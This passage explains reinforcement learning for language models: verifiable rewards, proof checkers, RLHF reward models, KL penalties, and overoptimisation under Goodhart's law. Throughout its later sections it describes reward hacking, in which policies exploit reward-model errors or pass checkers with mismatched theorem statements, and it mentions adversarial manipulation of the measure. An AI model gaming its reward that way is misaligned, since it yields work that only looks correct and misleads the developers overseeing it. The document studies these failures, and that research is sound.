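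Other work reports gains that the base model can't match with more attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that most RLVR runs were too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent version of the policy, so the penalty didn't hold the policy near its starting point.

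On some mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the original at pass@1 but worse at high k, as Yue and colleagues had found. On programming and several kinds of logic puzzle, it stayed ahead at every k, and it did very well on some puzzles where the original model had failed on every attempt. It gained most on the tasks that the original model was worst at. The original model had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, though, so it wasn't a plain base model.

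When researchers test a model on real problems, they can't easily tell what it has already seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues avoided this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by inventing functions that transform strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. A model first learned what each function does. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The trained model could then solve problems that nested more functions than those it had trained on. A model that imitated correct solutions to the same kind of problem didn't generalise in this way, and neither did one that had practised only single functions with reinforcement learning. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different task, provided the model knew that task's basic operations.

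Work in 2026 has moved towards choosing better training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the ceiling to the lack of signal from failed groups, because the problems that most require new ways of reasoning produce no reward. It proposes comparing the trained and base models at the same large k. If pass@1 rises but pass@k stays at or below the base model's, training has only shifted probability among solutions the model already had. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve. The paper argues that a curriculum, which orders the problems to suit the learner, can produce this expansion.

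The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Short training runs on problems that a model can already solve occasionally mainly make it more reliable, and can make its answers less varied. Longer runs with varied or well-ordered problems have enabled models to solve problems that they had failed in every attempt tested before. Those models may still have had a small chance of success, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

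### When the starting rate is one in a billion

The practical measure of a model's ability to write a proof is how many attempts it would need. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model has some chance of writing any proof, but so does a program that picks letters at random. If any chance above zero counted as ability, training could never give a model an ability it lacked.

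An earlier model that can produce a proof only once in a billion attempts is of no practical use to someone who needs the proof. At that rate, 256 attempts have about a 1 in 4 million chance of including a success, and it takes about 700 million attempts to have an even chance. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes. If every message had been a separate attempt at those odds, the whole effort would have had about a 0.3% chance of success.

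Making a model more reliable can also produce something that looks like a new ability. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half of the time, so its success rate is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. The model would learn nothing from practising this problem with GRPO. But it solves problems with five such steps 3% of the time, so a group of eight answers contains a success 22% of the time. Suppose practice on these raises the model's reliability to 80% per step. It now solves 10-step problems 11% of the time and can practise on those. At 95% per step, it solves the 30-step problem 21% of the time.

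In this example, the model never learned a step that it couldn't already take. Training made it more reliable at single steps, so it learned to complete whole proofs, which it practically never did before. AlphaProof's easier variants and the nested string functions seem to work in a similar way.

The distinction matters more when the difficulty lies in one step. If a proof needs a single idea to which the model gives a probability of one in a billion, and no easier problem uses that idea, the model has nothing to practise on. AlphaGo Zero's random noise helped with a milder version of this problem, but the program chose among at most 362 moves. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step, and most random choices produce nonsense.

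New information can make such an idea more likely without any training, and people often make discoveries this way too. Claude based its operator on a construction it had read nine days before the proof was finished, and added a new way of coupling the blocks. Before reading that construction, the model might have been much less likely to find the proof, though nobody has published a test of this.

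### What each check certifies

A model can learn from an unlikely solution only if the reward function scores it as a success. Passing some of the checks that developers use is much stronger evidence that a solution is correct than passing others.

| Check | What a success shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for a program | The program gave the right outputs on the cases tested | Its behaviour on every other case |
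| Answer match | The final answer equals the reference | The reasoning, or the reference itself |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the one that people meant |

Tests are the loosest of these when they are few, and they leave room for reward hacking.

A matching answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The worked example of GRPO would look the same if the model had guessed. On a question with four options, random guessing gets two answers in eight right on average, and in that case each correct guess receives an advantage of +1.73. Over many questions, the effects of lucky guesses on the model's general reasoning habits mostly cancel out, because bad arguments don't lead to the right option more often than to the others. But repeated training on one question can teach the model the answer without teaching it why that answer is right.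 *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding outcomes doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning can be verified or that its answer depends on that reasoning.

Proof checkers are far stricter, and the invariant subspace problem shows why this is valuable. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo, both specialists in the field, announced a positive solution to the problem. They withdrew the paper after a gap was found within days. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step immediately.

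The formal statement must still match the intended one. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that no machine checks this for Claude's proof, and that Anthropic lists small differences between the Lean version and the paper, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself went through the formal definitions and found that they do state the Hilbert-space problem. It also ran the proof through three separate checkers. To test the proof further, it deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean then rejected the proof.

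That kind of inspection is useful. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released in October didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. A model rewarded for passing the checker would have received full reward for each of those mismatched files.

A correct proof can also leave people without an explanation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, and six checkers accept it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. In *Working with academic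 communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI similarly calls the manuscripts of its own results "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A proof checker rewards only correctness, so training on that reward does not favour proofs that people can follow.

Most requests to a chatbot have none of these checks. To train R1 to be helpful in general conversation, DeepSeek used reward models fitted to preferences. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

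## What happens when the reward is a model of human judgement?

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People would have compared pairs of Go positions and picked the one they liked better. Developers would have fit a reward model to about 100,000 of these comparisons, then trained the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expected this to cause problems, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM*.

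Karpathy gave two reasons. People's preferences could mislead, because a position may look good and still be lost. Training would also find positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the reward model happens to score highly. He considered these accidental high scores the worse problem. He gave the example of a chatbot that starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates this as excellent.

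Karpathy said that nobody had yet convincingly achieved "actual" reinforcement learning for language models in an open domain. He was writing five months before DeepSeek's R1 made checkable rewards popular, but several tasks on his list, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, still have no exact reward. He also thought RLHF was useful on balance, partly because choosing the best of several poems is easier than writing one.

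### How comparisons become a reward

Reward models learn from comparisons because people find it hard to put a number on quality. Chess experts, for example, can't give precise values for positions, so in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz turned the comments in annotated games into preferences between positions.

The usual way to get a score from comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

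1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first output leads by 1 and to 88% if it leads by 2. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares these scores with Elo ratings, and a lead of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities.

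To train the reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the person prefers A and 1.31 when the person prefers B. If 75% of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, points higher. The score therefore reflects how often people prefer an answer, which may differ from how much better it is.

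The formula also implies that people almost never err when the difference is large. With a lead of 7, they would choose the worse option only about once in 1,000 times. People misread or misclick more often than that, however obvious the choice, so *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allows for a constant chance of error.

In the earlier two-move example from Go, experts won 50% of their games with move A and 60% with move B. Suppose 75% of the raters nevertheless prefer the position after A, perhaps because B looks ugly. The reward model then scores A 1.10 higher than B, and reinforcement learning makes A, the worse move, more likely. Collecting another 100,000 comparisons would only measure the raters' preference more precisely.

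### What the KL penalty does

The usual RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For any one prompt, we can write down the policy that maximises it:

best probability of answer y = starting probability of y × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerators for all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, rewrite the objective as

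β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of the policy from the one in the formula).

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two policies are the same.

Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 10% and scores 1 point more than each of the others. With β = 0.5, its numerator is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739 and the other answers' numerators add up to 0.9, so its probability rises to 0.739/1.639, or 45%. With β = 0.1, its numerator is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and its probability rises to 99.96%.

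The formula works the same way when the score is wrong. In the Go example, the imitator played A 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. The score wrongly puts A ahead by ln 3, which multiplies these odds by 9 when β = 0.5. The program then plays A 98.8% of the time, and its win rate falls from 51% to 50.1%. A lower β would move it even closer to always playing A.

Because the reward appears in an exponent, a modest increase in the reward model's error can greatly change the best policy. Suppose a nonsense answer has a starting probability of one in a million. If the reward model overrates it by 1 point relative to everything else, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives it a probability of 2.2%. If the error is 2 points, that probability rises to 99.8%. The formula describes the optimum of the objective, but a real training run may stop well short of it because it may never sample such a rare answer.

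### Games with a learned reward

Researchers trained game programs on human comparisons long before chatbots existed. For *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro recorded his own choices in 400 games of backgammon, playing both sides. He trained a network to score the position after each move he chose higher than the positions after the alternatives, of which there were typically about 20. The network gave each position a single score, as a modern reward model does.

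The resulting program played the legal move with the highest score. It won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program, and 42% of 400 games against Tesauro himself. Choosing among 20 ordinary moves is much weaker optimisation than Karpathy's proposal, because it gives the program little opportunity to find positions that the network scores too highly.

His later program, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of games instead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that backgammon experts had come to reject many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. A reward model fitted to their earlier judgements would have learned those mistakes, however many experts had contributed.

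*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) came closer to Karpathy's experiment. The researchers hid the score in nine Atari games and trained programs on a learned reward instead. Each program first imitated an expert game tester. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from the choices. The program trained on the reward model's scores while the annotator kept comparing new clips, up to 6,800 pairs in all.

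The programs did better than pure imitation in most of the games and beat the expert in two, Pong and Enduro, so a learned reward can take a program past its demonstrator. In most runs, though, the annotator was another program that compared clips by their true score. When human contractors compared the clips, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to favour clips where the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This sometimes created "reward pits", where the program kept repeating a useless behaviour.

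The researchers also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new programs on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs found loopholes that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the true score collapsed. These reward models came from the best of several runs, and the researchers had repeated only the runs with the automatic annotator, so the comparisons used to train the models were presumably accurate. If so, a reward model's accidental high scores can ruin training even when nobody's preferences are misleading.

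Human comparisons are also slow to collect. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that one person provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour, and a choice between two options gives at most one bit. At 300 an hour, Karpathy's 100,000 comparisons would take one person about 330 hours, whereas AlphaGo Zero got the results of 4.9 million games in three days.

A program can also learn from pairs of positions without relying on human taste. *DeepChess* (2017) describes a network that learned to tell which of two positions came from a game that White had won. A million won positions and a million lost ones provide two trillion training pairs, because each pair can appear in either order. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a language model learned Go from a reward based on the ten best moves found by the Go program KataGo and their estimated win rates. KataGo's estimates are also learned,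 but from finished games rather than human judgement. The language model might still inherit KataGo's errors, such as its tendency to misjudge large rings of stones.

### Measuring overoptimisation

In Atari, researchers can check the true score at any time. To do the same for a chatbot, they would have to pay people to rate its answers throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Its score, the *gold reward*, stood in for what people really want. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the proxy reward and measured how the gold reward changed.

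They optimised it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy model selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-n does not train the policy further, but it changes the probability of each final answer. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. (For small changes in a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence, so d is a more natural measure of distance.) Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

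best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b ln d).

The reward starts at zero, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly they disappear. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table shows examples with invented values of a and b.

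| Method | a | b | Gold reward at its peak | KL divergence at the peak | KL divergence when the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 nats (n ≈ 150) | 16 nats (n ≈ 24 million) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 55 nats | 403 nats |

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so the same divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak in the experiments.

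The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be exactly right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy model picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy reward but a negative gold reward. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold model rated this answer slightly higher than the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect judge either. Results for individual prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

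With a larger proxy model, the policy could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for proxy models of every size, while b was smaller for larger ones. In the invented example, reducing b from 0.1 to 0.08 would move the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raise the gold reward there from 0.74 to 1.25.

More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxy models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold reward, while one pass through 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. The researchers tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

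At any given divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

The proxy models learned from comparisons that always agreed with the gold reward. The fall in gold reward therefore came from the proxies' errors, as in the Atari experiment with frozen reward models. The study does not cover the further harm that misleading human preferences could do. Errors in a proxy can reduce or reverse the gains from optimisation, depending on how the errors are distributed.

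### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers often judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which it ranks the better answer higher. But even with an accurate reward model, a policy can learn slowly if the scores are too close together. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks every pair correctly, but every answer's advantage is close to zero, so policy gradient updates are tiny.

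Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the earlier result on vanishing gradients to show how much this can slow training down. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the reward variance measures how much the scores of the starting policy's answers differ. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach far more slowly than a very inaccurate one.

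They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model in place of the true reward. They put all the rewards on the same scale, including one that kept the true ranking of answers but compressed the differences between their scores.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
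| Reward model trained on answers from an existing dataset | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True ranking with compressed scores | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. One learned reward even worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the prompts. With longer training, the improvement from a learned reward levels off sooner and can turn into a decline. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer the training lasts.

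In self-play between equal players, a win-or-lose reward has the largest possible variance. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the samples, so a compressed reward that preserves the ranking would work perfectly.

The best reward model depends on the policy. One that clearly separates a weak model's answers may score a stronger model's answers almost equally. A reward model trained only on an existing dataset correctly ranked 76% of answer pairs from that dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A high score on a standard benchmark can therefore be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only the policy's answers.

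### Do judges that reason make better teachers?

An AI judge can write out its reasoning before it chooses between two answers, or it can choose directly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared both kinds as judges of short stories. They first trained a large gold judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the one with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce the gold judge's choices.

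The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size when they compared fixed pairs of human-written stories. The researchers then used the judges to train policies. For each prompt, a policy wrote two stories and the judge chose one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then made the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one, without computing a numerical reward. The policy continued to write new pairs as it was trained. Its Elo rating came from the gold judge's comparisons.

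The judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of the eight matched settings.

| Policy size (parameters) | Judge size (parameters) | Lead in peak Elo with the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
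| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals exclude zero in five settings. They don't account for how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

Policies trained with a reasoning judge also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 Elo points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. The largest policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked after about 130 of 460 steps, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Training the judge for longer didn't always help. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate was better for training policies than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

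Raychev and colleagues suggest that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that lead to the right verdict on human stories but become unreliable as the policy's writing changes. They didn't test this explanation. Their experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they trained the reasoning judges with GRPO and the direct judges with supervised fine-tuning.

The gold judge may also have favoured the direct judges, since it too answered directly and came from the same family of models. When a different AI judge compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the policies with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

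A high rating didn't guarantee variety. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time can't detect that thousands of others start the same way.

Judge size had a clearer effect. With direct judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 Elo when the judge was the same size and at 1,719 when the judge had 14 billion parameters. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation.

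### What new comparisons can correct

The results of finished games kept correcting AlphaGo Zero's value network, but nothing corrects a frozen reward model. Developers who use PPO for RLHF also train a value network, but it learns to predict the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates flattery, an accurate value network will predict high scores for flattery.

Developers can correct a reward model by collecting new comparisons. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop. Developers fit the reward model to the comparisons so far, train the policy on it, have the new policy write pairs of answers, and ask people to compare them. Anthropic and Meta have used versions of this loop in training their Claude and Llama models. But if the policy almost never writes the best answer, that answer is unlikely to appear in a comparison.

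In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When the annotator kept giving feedback, a loophole showed up in the clips soon after the program began to use it, and the annotator could mark those clips down. The true score sometimes dropped for a while before this happened. Atari clips are short, though, and failures are usually easy to see.

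Karpathy was more pessimistic about language models. He expected that adding the strange answers to the training data would remove those answers, but that training would then produce others. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how far relabelling helps, again with a large reward model in place of people. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round.

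In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained with every variant tested.

It worked much better to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and to restart the policy from its original version each time. A policy continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. However, restarting also discards whatever the policy had learned correctly.

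Gao and colleagues had estimated the benefit of relabelling from their formula. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is b × d × ln k higher than with a single round. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. A second round adds 0.69 × b × d, a third adds 0.41 × b × d and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d. Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing gains, although their best method restarted the policy, which doesn't fit the assumption that distances add up.

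Updating the reward model continuously can greatly reduce the number of human choices needed for training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy as choices came in. Their reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, which the algorithm used to select informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a million choices to match a billion with ordinary RLHF.

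Relabelling worked in Wolf and colleagues' experiments because every new label agreed with the gold reward, but new human labels may repeat the original mistake. In the Go example, 75% of raters would still prefer the position after move A in every new round, so the reward model would keep scoring A higher. Playing the games to the end would show that B wins more often.

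## Why does further optimisation of an imperfect reward stop helping?

Picking the answer with the highest score favours good answers, but also answers that the judge overrates. Some kinds of judging error only slow progress, while others eventually reverse it, as in experiments by Gao and colleagues where the gold reward rose and then fell.

### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a question, and their true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores each answer by its quality plus an error, which follows the same distribution and is independent of quality. We keep the answer with the highest score.

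The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so a perfect judge would pick an answer of that quality on average. This judge's scores each add two independent draws, quality and error, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.58. Quality and error contribute equally to that average, so the winner's true quality averages 2.29 and the judge overrates it by 2.29 on average.

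| Number of answers | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The imperfect judge always picks an answer about 71% as good as the one a perfect judge would pick. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the answer it rated highest out of 1,000 would have a quality of only 1.45, but choosing from more answers would still help. Gains also slow down with a perfect judge, because exceptionally good answers are rare.

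This is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mechanism here is *regressional* Goodhart, which occurs whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. For example, a basketball team that picks players by height alone will get very tall players whose skill is less exceptional than their height.

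Strong selection also makes the score less informative. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.71 across all answers in the example, but only about 0.25 among the top-scoring one in 1,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection gets stronger. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

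Halving all the judge's scores gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, but it doesn't change which answer wins. A correction would improve the choice only if we knew which scores were less reliable and could discount those more heavily.

### When rare errors are enormous

Now suppose that the judge scores 9,999 answers in 10,000 exactly right. In the remaining one, some accidental feature of the text adds a bonus of at least 100 points, whatever the answer's quality. These bonuses differ from one another by far more than the answers differ in quality.

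With 100 answers, the winner's true quality averages about 2.5. With 1,000, it rises to 2.9, although there is a 10% chance that at least one answer has a bonus. With 10,000, that chance is 63% and the average quality drops to 1.4. With 100,000, about ten answers have a bonus, and the one with the largest bonus wins. Its true quality averages zero, the same as for an answer picked at random.

Errors like these have a *heavy tail*, meaning the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, stricter selection eventually returns average quality to its starting level. If errors and quality both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, quality keeps growing as the KL penalty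 weakens.

Normally distributed errors never make average quality fall, but other light-tailed errors can make it fall temporarily. If every bonus in the example were exactly 100 points, average quality would drop to about 1.5 with 100,000 answers. It would recover with more answers, because several would then have the same bonus and their quality would decide the winner.

Independent errors can't make the winner worse than an ordinary answer on average, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of winning. So they don't explain why the gold reward fell below its starting level in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Either the errors in that experiment depended on the quality of the answer, or the training went wrong in some other way.

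A KL penalty offers little protection when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose that for large x, the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A policy could give answers with errors above 10,000 once in every 1,000 replies and otherwise behave as before. These errors average 20,000, so the average reward would rise by about 20 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.01 nats. If the policy instead gave answers with errors above a million once in every 100,000 replies, the gain would be the same and the divergence would be only 0.00015 nats. If the errors were standard normal, raising their average by 20 would require a divergence of 200 nats.

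Kwa and colleagues point out that training may not find such policies, because others also score well. An upper limit on the reward rules such policies out, as in Go, where no single game can be worth more than a win.

To see whether real reward models have this weakness, the researchers examined two open ones, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, but one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the best example they found in 1% of replies would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, but the results suggest that heavy tails do not usually cause the falls seen in experiments.

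### When the judge is wrong about unfamiliar answers

Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that a judge's errors depend on the quality of the answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
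| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge looks reliable on the answers the model usually gives, since it ranks the good one well above the mediocre one. But it gives its highest score to the worst answer. We can calculate what happens as the KL penalty's weight β shrinks by using the formula for the best policy under that penalty.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true quality |
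|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, the policy mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers are left, the policy can raise the score further only by replacing good answers with bad ones. True quality ends up well below its starting level even though the judge's scores never exceed 0.64, so quality can fall without heavy tails.

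This is *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation leaves the range where the measure tracks the goal. Karpathy worried about this in Go positions unlike any in the comparisons, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. Most unusual strings of text are poor answers, so a high score for an unusual answer is more likely to be an error than a sign of a good answer.

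Selection can also fail when only the spread of the errors depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that is exactly right about answers with a quality above 1 or below −1, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers in between. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet if this judge chose among our 1,000 answers, the winner would almost always come from the middle group and have a true quality of about 0.4. Choosing among more answers, however many, could not reliably find one with a quality above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited if the worst answers have the heaviest-tailed errors.

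The other two mechanisms in *Embedded Agency* are *causal* and *adversarial* Goodhart. Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal kind with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. But padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

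### How much improvement can comparisons support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of answers, and each answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. If the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, its average true reward can rise by at most

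σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The limit therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the KL budget K or the logarithmic term for the data.

The proof derives a separate limit from each. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality. For any positive number t, t times the average gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × gain) under the starting policy. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its gains follow the normal distribution, and that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

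gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In the best-of-1,000 example, K is 5.9 and σ is 1, so the limit is 3.44, slightly above the 3.24 that a perfect judge achieved.

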